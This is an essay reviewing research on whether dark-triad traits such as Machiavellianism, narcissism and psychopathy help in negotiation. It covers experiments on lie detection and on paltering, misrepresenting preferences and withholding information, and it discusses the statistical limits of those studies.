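One might expect narcissists to bargain well because they think they deserve a lot. In *Narcissism and Negotiation* (Park, Ferrero and colleagues, 2013), which used a negotiation simulation with 70 MBA students, the more narcissistic students tended to gain economically but lose interpersonally. An earlier report, *The Light and Dark Side of Narcissism* (Ferrero, 2005), may help explain why. The most narcissistic negotiators claimed more money in a short negotiation, but they read their partners' feelings less accurately, and their partners rated them lower on warmth and trust. The two reports may well describe the same data, so they should not count as independent findings.

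If narcissists claimed more while reading their partners worse, their advantage probably didn't come from subtle manipulation. High demands seem a better explanation, and would fit the strong link between ambitious targets and price in Barry and Friedman's experiment.

However, Dejun Tony Kong found almost the reverse in a 2015 study of undergraduates, also described by the Program on Negotiation. Narcissistic students did not get better outcomes. They thought less of their partners' competence and trusted them less, yet their partners saw them as more benevolent and trustworthy than other negotiators. Both sets of results could be right, since the students, exercises and measures differed and narcissists are known for making good first impressions. But with samples like these, chance may explain the disagreement just as well.

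### Overlapping scales and small samples

The questionnaires for psychopathy and Machiavellianism measure much of the same thing, so the family-business experiment does not establish that only psychopathy matters in bargaining. In theory, a Machiavellian is patient and calculating while a psychopath is impulsive, and Christie excluded serious disturbance from his description of the manipulator. In practice, people who score high on one scale tend to score high on the other, because both measure callousness and a readiness to use people. When researchers put both scores into one analysis, the result for Machiavellianism reflects only what psychopathy does not already explain, which may be very little. Persson (2019), in *The Latent Structure of the Dark Triad*, argues for unifying the two traits.

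Some researchers now avoid the problem by combining traits. *Anti-Sociality Increases Strategic Game Play* uses a profile of high Machiavellianism and low empathy, trustworthiness and agreeableness. A study of 283 managers in India, reported in PsyPost's *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations* (2025), measured a "dark core" that dark personality traits share. Managers with darker personalities reported using more unethical tactics, including making false promises and misrepresenting facts. The study extends the research beyond students, but it relies on self-reports and does not show whether the tactics got the managers better deals.

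In nearly all of the bargaining experiments, students played for small prizes or none. Few students are likely to have extreme scores, and researchers sometimes set the cutoffs for high and low close together. On Mach V, which runs from 40 to 160, Benedict counted scores of 112 or more as high and 102 or less as low. Jang and colleagues blame highly structured tasks for hiding the effect of conscientiousness. Such tasks may also deny manipulators the room to improvise that Christie and Geis thought essential.

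The samples are small enough to be a serious weakness. Suppose Machiavellianism and true bargaining skill correlate at .30, a substantial relationship. Researchers would observe a weaker correlation because they measure both imperfectly. With a reliability of .65 for the questionnaire and .46 for the result of a single deal (the figure suggested by the 2008 study of MBA students), the expected correlation is .30 × √(.65 × .46), or about .16. A study would need around 290 people to have a good chance of detecting it. With 70 people, it would have a good chance of detecting only correlations of .33 or more.

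A null result from one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that Machiavellianism makes no difference to bargaining, but much better evidence that it makes no large difference. If high scorers generally outbargained others by a margin close to the one in the Con Game, the advantage should have appeared repeatedly, even in the small studies.

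## Whether manipulative people are good at reading and deceiving others

The Mach scale measures whether people approve of manipulation, but not whether they do it well. To test their skill, researchers need experiments in which some people lie and others try to catch them.

Early experiments disagreed about whether people high in Machiavellianism lie more convincingly than others. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) recount in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* that a 1970 experiment found that they did, but five further studies did not. DePaulo and Rosenthal (1979) used videotaped statements and found that high scorers on Machiavellianism were harder to catch, but a later study failed to replicate this. Geis and Moon (1981) found that high scorers lied better but were no better at spotting lies. A 1981 meta-analysis found no overall advantage for high scorers.

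### A game of lying and catching liars

Most of these experiments lacked live interaction, which might have hidden a real skill. Wright and colleagues therefore used a face-to-face game. They asked 75 adults for their private opinions on topics such as nuclear power and animal testing, then seated them in circles of five. On each turn, a tablet showed one player which topic to talk about and whether to lie about their opinion. The player spoke for 20 to 30 seconds, and the other four each judged whether the statement was true. Everyone made one true and one false statement on each of eight topics, and the best performers in each role could win £50.

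Scoring this game is less simple than it looks. A player who calls every statement a lie will catch every lie, but obviously can't tell lies from truths. The researchers used a measure from signal detection theory called *d′* ("d prime"), which corrects for this:

d′ = z(share of lies the player calls lies) − z(share of truths the player calls lies)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone who judges 60 percent of lies and 40 percent of truths to be lies scores 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. Someone who judges 90 percent of both to be lies scores zero.

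A speaker's score is calculated the same way, from the other players' judgments of that speaker. The score is zero if they suspect the speaker's lies and truths equally often, and negative if they find the lies more believable, so a low score means skilled lying. The researchers also calculated how believable each speaker was overall, whether lying or not, which may matter just as much for a negotiator because an honest offer also fails if nobody believes it.

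On average, players judged 51.5 percent of statements correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing. But better liars were also better at catching lies, with a correlation of −.47 between the two scores (negative because a lower speaker score means better lying). Wright and colleagues had found a similar link in an earlier version of the game, but two older studies without live interaction had not.

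Timing may partly explain the link between lying well and spotting lies. Players took an average of 5.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.1 seconds to start a true statement, and those with a smaller gap were harder to catch. A person who has learned that hesitation looks suspicious can use that knowledge both when lying and when judging whether someone else is lying.

The dark triad traits made no detectable difference to performance. The table shows how each trait correlated with each kind of performance, with signs reversed where necessary so that a positive number always means better performance.

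| | Lying skill | Lie detection | General credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .10 | −.03 | .10 |
| Narcissism | −.05 | −.15 | −.18 |
| Psychopathy | .06 | −.06 | −.05 |
| Acceptance of lying | .25 | −.02 | .09 |
| Self-deception | −.13 | −.20 | −.26 |

Only two of these correlations were statistically significant. People who found lying more acceptable lied better, and people prone to self-deception were less believable. The second result counts against the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others.

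Wright and colleagues suggest that people who accept lying get more practice at it. They found little support for the alternative explanation that such people feel less guilt or anxiety when they lie. But they tested 20 correlations between traits and performance, including five not in the table on how trusting players were as judges, and one of 20 would usually reach significance by chance. The finding about acceptance of lying is therefore weak evidence until it is replicated.

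The evidence that dark-triad traits give no advantage in lying is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. With 75 people, a correlation of .10 between Machiavellianism and lying skill has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.13 to .32. The experiment therefore makes a large advantage unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

A defender of Christie and Geis could also object that the game left manipulators little room to improvise. A tablet assigned the topics and when to lie, and players had no particular stake in the opinions they were defending. A real manipulator can choose a gullible victim, wait for a good moment and stay silent when a lie would be risky. If Machiavellian people are good at these things, the game would not have measured it. But these skills are different from telling a convincing lie, which is what people usually have in mind when they call someone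 a master manipulator.

### Why manipulators seem skilled

*The Dark Triad and Deception Perceptions* reports that people with dark-triad traits tend to believe that they are good at deceiving others but not, to any substantial degree, that they are good at detecting deception. Machiavellianism predicted this belief in their ability to deceive even after the researchers controlled for a range of other maladaptive traits. Similarly, Hyde and Grieve found that callous and deceitful people rated themselves as better at manipulating emotions.

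People could easily gain such confidence without skill. If listeners can barely tell lies from truths, most liars will succeed quite often, and people who lie a lot will succeed many times. Suppose listeners believe half of all lies. Someone who tells ten lies a week will succeed about 20 times a month, while a gifted liar who succeeds 80 percent of the time but lies only once a week will succeed about three times. The frequent liar will remember many successes and leave many more victims, who may later describe that person as a brilliant manipulator. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* (Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues, 2023) quotes a similar suggestion that psychopaths may owe their reputation as manipulators to how often they try.

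### Prisoners and civilians

If practice explains why some people lie well, a prison is a reasonable place to look for good liars. For *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison* (2025), Andreea Turi, who works in a maximum-security prison in Romania, adapted the game for 80 prisoners and compared them with 60 people from the community. They played in groups of six, and each person made ten statements, half of them lies. Turi also gave them a questionnaire measuring the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to justify doing so. The prisoners scored higher on it than the community group.

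Among the civilians, the better liars were again better at catching lies, but the link was weaker than before (−.28). Among the prisoners, there was no sign of a link (.04). Turi concludes that the general ability to deceive and detect deception exists in the community but not in prison. That may be too strong, because both estimates are very uncertain and the difference between them falls just short of statistical significance. Also, all the civilians wore face masks because of the pandemic, while only 43 of the prisoners did.

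The Dark Factor had almost no relationship with lying skill in either group (.04 and .05). Prisoners who found lying more acceptable did not lie reliably better either, so the study did not replicate the earlier experiment's one encouraging result for the practice theory. There is still some evidence that experience helps people catch lies. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025), a report on the published version of the study, notes that repeat offenders were slightly better at catching lies than other prisoners, although prisoners as a whole were less accurate than civilians.

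Prisoners with darker personalities were worse at catching lies, with a correlation of −.20. Dolan quotes Turi and a co-author as saying that dark traits affected deception in prison but not in the community. Yet Turi's thesis gives the same correlation for civilians, which Turi discounts because of insufficient evidence. The best guess from these data is that the relationship is similar in both groups.

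Aggressive prisoners and those who had trouble describing their own feelings were also worse at catching lies. The researchers suggest that hostility may take up attention needed to notice subtle cues. The study did not involve bargaining, but if the same happens in negotiations, a ruthless negotiator may be easier to bluff than a friendlier one.

Turi's review of 18 publications found much the same pattern as these two experiments, which do not settle the question alone. People with stronger dark-triad traits consistently lied more often, were more tolerant of lying and rated their own ability to lie more highly. But the results were inconsistent when researchers measured how well people actually lied or caught liars.

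### General intelligence

Intelligence might give manipulators an advantage that these small experiments missed. Clever people may find it easier to plan a complicated deception and keep a false story consistent. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested two opposing hypotheses in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people are more likely to be exploitative, perhaps because intelligence helps them avoid the consequences of antagonising others. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people resort to manipulation because they can't succeed by more respectable means.

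The data gave little support to either theory. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three dark traits ranged from −.05 to .03. Machiavellianism correlated slightly positively with intelligence among students (.08) and slightly negatively among other adults (−.04). Both correlations are tiny, but the difference is a reason for some caution about the bargaining experiments, most of which used students.

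A later meta-analysis by Michels, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covers 143 studies, but nearly all of them concern psychopathy, so it provides less evidence about manipulation than its size suggests. Only 15 of the results, from 1,901 people, concern Machiavellianism, and their average correlation with intelligence was .02. Psychopathy had a small negative correlation with intelligence (−.08), which came from its impulsive and criminal side. Its charming and manipulative side was unrelated to intelligence.

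Michels argues that there is little evidence that people who tend to manipulate others are good at it, though researchers have often assumed they are. Michels also rejects a question people sometimes ask, how dark personalities manage to manipulate others if they are no smarter than average, because it assumes that they succeed.

Intelligence appears to help people lie, at least in some circumstances. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, asked 400 people in Poland to argue for and against their real views on controversial topics, once in speech and once in writing. Three judges read each statement or transcript and decided whether it was sincere. People who did better on a test of abstract reasoning told more credible spoken lies, but intelligence explained only about 3 percent of the variation in credibility and made no reliable difference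 to written lies.

The researchers think this is because participants had to speak without preparation but could plan and edit what they wrote. The judges only read transcripts, so the advantage can't have come from a steady voice or an honest face. For negotiators, this suggests that quick thinking helps more in answering an unexpected question than in delivering a rehearsed bluff.

Intelligence is therefore a plausible example of an ability that serves both honest bargaining and deceit, but it probably links them only weakly. It correlated .40 with joint value in Barry and Friedman's lease experiment and, judging from the 3 percent, correlates about .17 with credible spoken lying. If nothing else connected the two skills, they would be expected to correlate at only about .07.

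### Emotional intelligence and cognitive empathy

Manipulating people may depend less on general intelligence than on reading their emotions. Someone can be poor at abstract puzzles but very good at noticing that a colleague is lonely or a buyer is desperate. Researchers have worried that emotional intelligence helps people manipulate others by faking emotions, flattering important people and exploiting others' feelings.

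Miao, Humphrey and colleagues pooled 38 studies in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (2018) and found that manipulative people tend to have less emotional intelligence. Emotional intelligence correlated at −.29 with Machiavellianism (13 samples, 4,748 people) and −.17 with psychopathy, and had no clear relationship with narcissism (.02). These estimates are corrected for measurement error, so the correlations in the original studies were weaker.

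The correlation was about the same in studies that used tests with right and wrong answers (−.31) as in those that relied on self-reports (−.27), which suggests that it doesn't arise just because Machiavellian people describe themselves as less caring. It differed more between Machiavellianism questionnaires, at −.37 with Mach IV and −.22 with a very short one called the Dirty Dozen.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a dark side of emotional intelligence. Their meta-analysis counts against the idea that emotionally intelligent people are typically manipulative, but a correlation of −.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism leaves room for many exceptions. If both traits follow normal distributions, about 203 people in 1,000 will be above average on both, compared with 250 if the traits were unrelated. Roughly two in five people with above-average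 Machiavellianism would therefore also have above-average emotional intelligence.

Emotional intelligence also includes managing one's own emotions, which may have little to do with understanding a victim. Duradoni and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of a narrower trait, cognitive empathy. Around 80 percent of the correlations between cognitive empathy and Machiavellianism were negative, as were about 90 percent of those for psychopathy. For narcissism, 21 correlations were positive and 13 were negative.

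Some studies go against the general trend. The largest sample in the review, 1,035 people studied by Turner and colleagues, showed a slight positive correlation (.09) between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy. Gojković and colleagues found .13, and Tobin found .20 for psychopathy. Results varied much more between studies than chance alone would explain, so a single average would hide real differences, perhaps between populations or questionnaires.

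Most of the studies also measured cognitive empathy by self-report. The questionnaires typically ask whether people try to see things from someone else's point of view, which again measures habit rather than ability. This is a serious problem for research on manipulators, because a con artist might have no interest in how most people feel but be excellent at working it out when there's money to be made. The adult psychopaths in Drayton's work were similar in that they could take another person's perspective but did not always do so. Narcissists present the opposite problem, because they tend to overrate their abilities but generally scored in the normal range when researchers gave them actual tasks.

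In *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013) gave 107 young French adults a performance test as well as a questionnaire. In the test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Those high in Machiavellianism did worse on this test (a correlation of −.25) and also reported less cognitive empathy on the questionnaire (−.37). However, the test and the questionnaire correlated at only .18, so they probably don't measure the same thing.

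In this study, scores on the eyes test correlated at −.30 with the part of the Mach scale that measures a cynical view of human nature, but at only −.12 with the part about using deceit. The difference could easily be chance, because the sample is small and these parts of the scale are short and unreliable. If the difference is real, poor scores may have more to do with cynicism than with deceitfulness, possibly because people who expect the worst of everyone misread friendly or neutral expressions.

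Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether Machiavellian people are good mind readers. Al Aïn and colleagues cite a study by Paal and Bereczkei that found no relationship between Machiavellianism and theory of mind in adults, a study by Lyons and colleagues that found a negative relationship, and several papers that describe Machiavellians as excellent mind readers. Some studies found that Machiavellians understand other people's feelings perfectly well and lack only affective empathy, the tendency to share those feelings. Overall, the evidence favours a small deficit or no difference, and gives little support to the idea that manipulators are unusually good at understanding people.

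### One ability with two uses

Even if manipulative people are not especially perceptive, perceptiveness could still be useful for manipulation. Evolutionary psychologists have long debated a related idea, the *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis*, which Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne did much to develop. According to it, primates evolved their intelligence largely to cope with social competition, in which they deceive rivals and form alliances against them. Michels points out that the term comes from evolutionary psychology, not personality research. The hypothesis could be true even though people with high Mach scores have average intelligence, because low scorers would have inherited the same abilities.

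The main rival theory based on cooperation is the *Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis* of Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello. They accept that competition shaped primate intelligence in general, but argue that the skills peculiar to humans, such as pursuing shared goals, communicating and teaching, developed through cooperation. The two theories differ on why people became good at understanding each other. Neither can be used to predict how a negotiator will use that understanding today, because people can use it to cooperate or to deceive, whichever purpose it evolved for.

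*The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Stéphane Côté and colleagues, 2011) measured people's knowledge of how to regulate emotions effectively, which is one part of emotional intelligence. In the first study, people who placed more importance on being moral behaved more generously in a social dilemma, and this relationship was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions. In the second, people high in Machiavellianism treated others worse, and this relationship was also stronger among those with more knowledge. The knowledge seems to have amplified the motives people already had.

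This can be true even though emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism are negatively correlated overall. For example, a company might have 80 considerate employees who each do a colleague a favour every week, and 20 exploitative ones who each take advantage of a colleague every week. If a course in emotional skills made everyone 25 percent more effective at what they were trying to do, the company would have 100 favours a week instead of 80, and 25 cases of exploitation instead of 20. The course would probably look like a success in a survey of average behaviour, but the people being exploited would be worse off.

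Experiments on perspective taking support a similar view of cognitive empathy, with the advantage that researchers assigned people to use it. Galinsky and colleagues found that it helped negotiators both discover trades and claim a larger share, with no sign that they needed deceit to do so. But Pierce and colleagues found that thinking about a competitor's likely tactics made students more willing to use unethical tactics themselves. Using cognitive empathy can therefore change people's motives as well as amplify existing ones. For example, an honest negotiator who tries to anticipate a ruthless opponent may conclude that deceit is only self-defence.

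In practice, it may matter whether negotiators think about the other side's interests, as Galinsky's buyers did, or about its tactics, as Pierce's students did. Researchers would need to compare the two instructions in the same negotiation to know whether this difference explains the results, since the experiments also differed in many other ways.

### Why these correlations do not chain together

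The findings on emotional intelligence do not show that Machiavellian people are worse negotiators. Emotionally intelligent people tend to get better results in negotiations, and Machiavellian people tend to have less emotional intelligence, but the correlations are too weak to support that conclusion.

Suppose that emotional intelligence correlates at .20 with bargaining results. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the example. Its correlation with Machiavellianism, from the meta-analysis, is −.29. If a and b are the two known correlations, the third must lie within these limits:

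ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here ab is .20 × −.29, or −.058, and the square root is .938, so the correlation between Machiavellianism and bargaining results could be anywhere from −1.00 to .88. The midpoint, −.058, would be the expected correlation if emotional intelligence were the only thing connecting the two, but there is no good reason to assume that.

The range is so wide because emotional intelligence would account for only 4 percent of the variation in bargaining results and about 8 percent of the variation in Machiavellianism. Many other factors could connect the two. A Machiavellian buyer might be poor at reading the seller's feelings but comfortable sitting through an awkward silence after making a low offer. If such composure helps more in haggling than reading feelings does, Machiavellian buyers could get better prices despite their lower emotional intelligence.

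Among three variables, two of the correlations determine whether the third is positive or negative only if their squares add up to more than 1. Two correlations of .70 are not enough, because their squares add up to .98, and correlations that strong are rare in personality research.

The same problem affects more flattering arguments about manipulators. Wright and colleagues found that good liars tend to be good at catching lies, which sounds useful in a negotiation. Even if lie detection correlated with bargaining results at .47, as strongly as it did with lying skill in their experiment, the correlation between lying skill and bargaining results could be anywhere from −.56 to 1.00. Good liars could therefore be better negotiators than other people, or considerably worse.

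## What lying gains in a single negotiation

Whatever a negotiator's personality, a lie may get them a better deal, but it can also go wrong. For the job candidate who might start a month early, doing so costs $1,000 and is worth $3,000 to the company, so an honest, even split of the $2,000 gain leaves each side $1,000 better off.

Now suppose the candidate claims that starting early would cost $2,500. The company believes this and splits the apparent $500 gain evenly by paying $2,750. The candidate gains $1,750 and the company gains $250. The total gain is still $2,000, but the lie has moved $750 of it from the company to the candidate. If the candidate instead claims a cost of $3,500, the company decides that an early start isn't worth it, and both sides lose their share of the $2,000.

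Every extra $100 of invented cost earns the candidate $50, unless the claimed cost exceeds the company's limit and the deal falls through. Candidates rarely know that limit, so lying is a gamble. Suppose an early start is equally likely to be worth $3,000 or $2,000 to the company. An honest candidate gains $750 on average. A candidate who claims a cost of $2,500 gains $1,750 half the time and nothing the other half, or $875 on average. The lie earns the candidate an extra $125 on average but costs the company $625, because half of the deals fall through and the rest are on worse terms.

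A smaller lie would work better here. If the candidate claims a cost of $1,900, the company agrees in both cases and the candidate gains $1,200 on average. A liar's gain therefore depends on how well they guess the other side's limit, and skill at reading people could help with that.

### Kinds of deception

The candidate could mislead the company in several ways, and not all of them involve saying something false.

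| Kind of deception | What it means | What the candidate might do |
|---|---|---|
| Lie of commission | Making a false statement | Say that a $2,500 holiday is non-refundable when it isn't |
| Lie of omission | Leaving out relevant information, or not correcting a mistake | Keep quiet when the recruiter assumes that the holiday is non-refundable |
| Paltering | Misleading someone with true statements | Say "We paid $2,500 for that holiday" without mentioning the refund |
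| Bluffing about one's limit | Misstating the worst terms one would accept | Say "I couldn't do it for less than $2,500" |
| False emotion | Pretending to feel something | Act heartbroken about the holiday |

These categories overlap. A bluff about one's limit is usually a false statement, but negotiators treat it differently from other false statements. *Fifty Shades of Deception* (Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer) cites the view that such bluffing is so common that negotiators should expect it. People are fairly tolerant of negotiators who misstate their interests, but much less tolerant of lies about material facts, which can amount to fraud. One reason may be that limits and preferences are vague. The candidate might not know whether the lowest payment they would accept is $1,000 or $1,200, but they do know whether the holiday is refundable.

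According to the same review, people judge false emotion less harshly than false information, and omissions less harshly than paltering or outright lies. But they may still dislike using a tactic that others would forgive. *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* found in experiments that people were reluctant to use anger as a tactic because of a general discomfort with faking it.

Experienced negotiators admit to a good deal of deception. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. In at least some of their negotiations, 57 percent lied by omission, 52 percent paltered and 21 percent lied outright. When they paltered, 32 percent thought they were being honest, compared with 23 percent for omissions and 5 percent for outright lies. So the executives judged their own palters somewhat more leniently than their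 omissions, the reverse of the ranking in *Fifty Shades of Deception*.

People will even accept worse odds to avoid an outright lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants could tell the truth or lie by saying that it never had. Others could tell the truth or palter by saying that it had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Telling the truth gave a 30 percent chance of a sale, which earned a $1 bonus. Paltering raised the chance to 60 percent, and lying raised it to 80 percent. Of those who could palter, 71 percent did so, compared with 55 percent of those who could lie, even though lying was more likely to earn the bonus.

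### Pretending to disagree

Some lies are harder to spot because the counterpart gets what they asked for. Suppose the company wants the candidate to work in its Boston office, and the candidate also prefers Boston. The candidate can pretend to prefer New York, then "give in" on Boston in return for another $500.

*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studied this trick in a laboratory simulation, where participants used it in 28 percent of negotiations. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the other side offered it. Participants were more likely to use the trick if they were mainly out for themselves, and less likely if both sides had realised that they wanted the same thing.

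Negotiators who used the trick got favourable outcomes. The best predictor of those outcomes was how much they aimed to get, not how accurately they understood the other side, which suggests that the trick takes nerve more than insight. But participants chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been ambitious people who would have got good deals anyway.

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, computer scientists who design negotiating software, explain why this kind of lie is so effective. In their example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values each apple at $10 and doesn't want the oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets $20 worth of fruit. If she pretends to like all the fruit equally, three pieces each looks fair. She takes the apples,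 which are worth $30 to her, and he gets $15 worth of oranges with no reason to think the deal is unfair.

In this example the lie raises the total value from $40 to $45, because the third apple goes to the person who values it more. So lying about one's preferences doesn't always destroy value, even though it takes some from the counterpart. The lie is also easy to believe, because people tend to assume that the other side wants what they want.

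Gratch and colleagues then asked 75 people online to imagine dividing fruit with an opponent. Everyone received the same lopsided offer, but what the opponent had said beforehand varied. The offer was accepted by 88 percent of participants when the opponent had falsely claimed to share their preferences, compared with 58 percent when the opponent had been honest and 56 percent when the opponent had revealed nothing. Participants trusted the liar about as much as the others.

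This shows that a lie can disguise an unfair offer, but not that liars do better than honest people who make fair offers. The honest opponent in the experiment revealed that there was more to share and then tried to keep it.

The lie has its own risks. If the woman claims to love oranges before she knows what the man wants, he may offer them to her, and she'll have to accept them or admit that she lied. He can also test her by suggesting that he take the apples and she take the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind.

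### Keeping quiet about a fault

A seller with something to hide may not need to lie. Schweitzer and Croson's *Curtailing Deception* (1999) reports one study with 80 people and another with 74 negotiating pairs. In one simulation, the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, sellers never disclosed the fault unless buyers asked a direct question. According to Nextgov's *How to negotiate with a liar* (2016), 61 percent of sellers admitted the fault when asked, and 39 percent lied.

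Direct questions therefore greatly reduced deception overall, although they may have led some people to lie instead of keeping quiet. The results show that deception depends heavily on what the other side asks, but they don't show how much the deceivers earned.

The wording of a question also affects how much people disclose. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of question. A prospective tenant might ask "How are the neighbours?", "The neighbours are quiet, right?" or "How noisy are the neighbours?" Questions that assumed a problem, like the third, got people to disclose more unfavourable information, including in face-to-face job recruitment meetings. People inferred that whoever asked such a question was assertive and already knew something. However, people thought less of those who asked assertive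 questions about uncommon behaviour.

A determined liar will lie even in answer to a good question. The Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation* repeats Schweitzer and Croson's advice to check important claims independently and get warranties in writing.

### What paltering earns

In two further experiments, Rogers and colleagues chose at random which buyers would deceive. Both involved the sale of a piece of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing.

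In the first, 80 students played the seller, and the buyers secretly worked for the researchers. Every buyer planned a commercial development. When the students asked about this, some buyers told the truth and some claimed to be planning housing. Others paltered, with statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Finally, the sellers learned the buyers' real plans.

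| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price | Sellers who expected commercial use | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

Paltering misled sellers nearly as well as lying did, and the prices sellers would accept did not differ reliably between the two. Before the truth came out, sellers trusted all the buyers about equally. Afterwards, their interest in negotiating with the same buyer again fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had lied or paltered. Buyers who palter to protect their reputations may be making a mistake, since sellers who found out did not seem to care much that the buyer's statements had been true.

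This experiment could not show whether deception makes people lose deals. The buyers always wrote down $60 million as the most they would pay, and a deal went through whenever the seller's figure was lower. Only three sellers asked for more than $60 million, and all three had heard the truth.

In the second experiment, both sides were ordinary participants. They had about eight minutes to negotiate by online chat, and the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Among buyers who reached a deal, those told to palter earned $1.6 million (16 percent) more than those told to answer honestly. But 7 of the 47 pairs with a buyer told to palter failed to agree, compared with 1 of the 51 other pairs. When these failures are included, the two groups of buyers earned nearly the same on average, $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

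The sellers did much worse when buyers were told to palter. Their average gain works out at about $8 million, compared with about $11 million when buyers were told to be honest. Any price between $38 million and $60 million would have left both sides better off, so every failed negotiation wasted $22 million in possible gains. As in the start-date example, buyers who deceived won a larger share of the gains when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals.

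With only eight failures, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Many buyers also ignored their instructions, so the experiment may understate both the gains and the risks. Of those told to be honest, only 51 percent were fully honest about their plans, and 20 percent paltered. When Rogers and colleagues compared buyers by what they had actually said, paltering was still associated with more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant. That comparison has a different weakness, because people who choose to palter probably differ from people who don't.

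Another reason for caution is that Francesca Gino co-authored *Artful Paltering*. Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, has published evidence of fraud in four other papers she co-authored. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page for recording where the data in *Artful Paltering* came from and whether Gino helped collect them. Suspicion about other papers doesn't make this paper's results false, but they need independent replication more than most.

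### Confidence and lying

If lying is a gamble, confident people may be more willing to take it. To test this, Gaspar and Schweitzer (2019), in *Confident and Cunning*, gave people a negotiation test and told them that they had scored in either the 97th or the 47th percentile, regardless of their answers. In the first study, those given the higher score were more likely to think that their deception would go undetected in a negotiation.

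Another study measured what people did. Its analysis included 201 participants, who each tried to sell a used iPod that had frozen twice. They thought they were chatting with a buyer, but it was a computer program, which asked, "it doesn't have any problems, does it?" Half of the participants with flattering scores hid the fault, compared with 35 percent of the others. Minson and colleagues found that questions worded like the program's are less effective at getting the truth.

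Gaspar and Schweitzer assigned the scores at random, so the two groups should have been equally skilled on average. Confidence therefore seems to make people lie more even when they are no more skilled. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the results of all three studies that manipulated confidence were only just statistically significant.

Two other studies measured confidence with questionnaires instead and found that confident people said they were more likely to use deception. Some of that link may reflect ordinary hard bargaining, because the "deception" questionnaire asked about opening with a demand far above what one hopes to get, as well as about false promises and misrepresented information.

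Outside the laboratory, confidence may partly reflect skill. Gaspar and Schweitzer cite several studies in which people who were confident in their negotiating ability got better results, as Elfenbein's review would suggest. But confidence can also improve results without reflecting prior skill, for instance by making people persist longer. Sounding confident doesn't always help. Columbia Business School describes research by Malia Mason and colleagues in which blunt offers made an impasse more likely, and negotiators did better on average when they softened an assertive offer with hedging language.

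This suggests one way good negotiators could come to lie more than others. They succeed, become confident, and start to think they won't get caught, which would make them more willing to deceive but no better at it. A competing theory predicts that skilled people lie less because they can reach their goals by other means. The experiments count against this theory only for people who feel skilled. Nobody in them actually became a better negotiator, so they can't show how people behave when they have a good alternative to lying.

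### Withholding information

A skilled negotiator can avoid giving away their limit without deceiving anyone, although people sometimes argue otherwise. A candidate, for example, can say nothing about what an early start would cost. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (Cramton and Dees, 1993) makes a similar distinction between prudently concealing one's preferences and misrepresenting them. When someone withholds information, the counterpart at least knows that something is missing, whereas a palter is meant to make the counterpart think they have the answer.

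The land-sale experiments compared deceivers with buyers who were told to reveal the most valuable thing they knew, that they planned a commercial development. No buyers were told to withhold this information. Part of the deceivers' advantage may therefore have come from keeping the plan secret, not from creating a false belief. A buyer who said "I'd rather not discuss our plans" might have kept some of the advantage, or might have made the seller suspicious and lost it.

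Refusing to answer does have social drawbacks. Brad Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer therefore studied deflection, which means answering a question with another question, in eight experiments for *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2019). HKUST (2022) gives the example of a job applicant who has no other offers and is asked, "Do you have any other offers?" The applicant might reply by asking how soon the company needs to decide. A 2017 poster by Bitterly and Schweitzer on an early version of this research reports that deflection can reduce the economic cost of honesty, the damage that deception does to a reputation, and the offence caused by refusing to answer.

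Deflection can be meant to mislead, since an applicant may hope the interviewer will wrongly infer that there are other offers. It can also work less well than a lie. In the fruit experiment, people were much less likely to accept a lopsided offer from an opponent who revealed nothing than from one who lied. They were about as likely to accept it from an opponent who revealed nothing as from an honest one.

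Withholding also makes it easier to lower a demand later. Suppose an early start is worth only $2,000 to the company. A candidate who has asked for $2,500 without giving a reason can come down to $1,800 and still gain $800, but one who has invented a $2,500 loss can't accept $1,800 without looking foolish or revealing the lie. A candidate can therefore demand just as much without lying, and with less risk of losing the deal.

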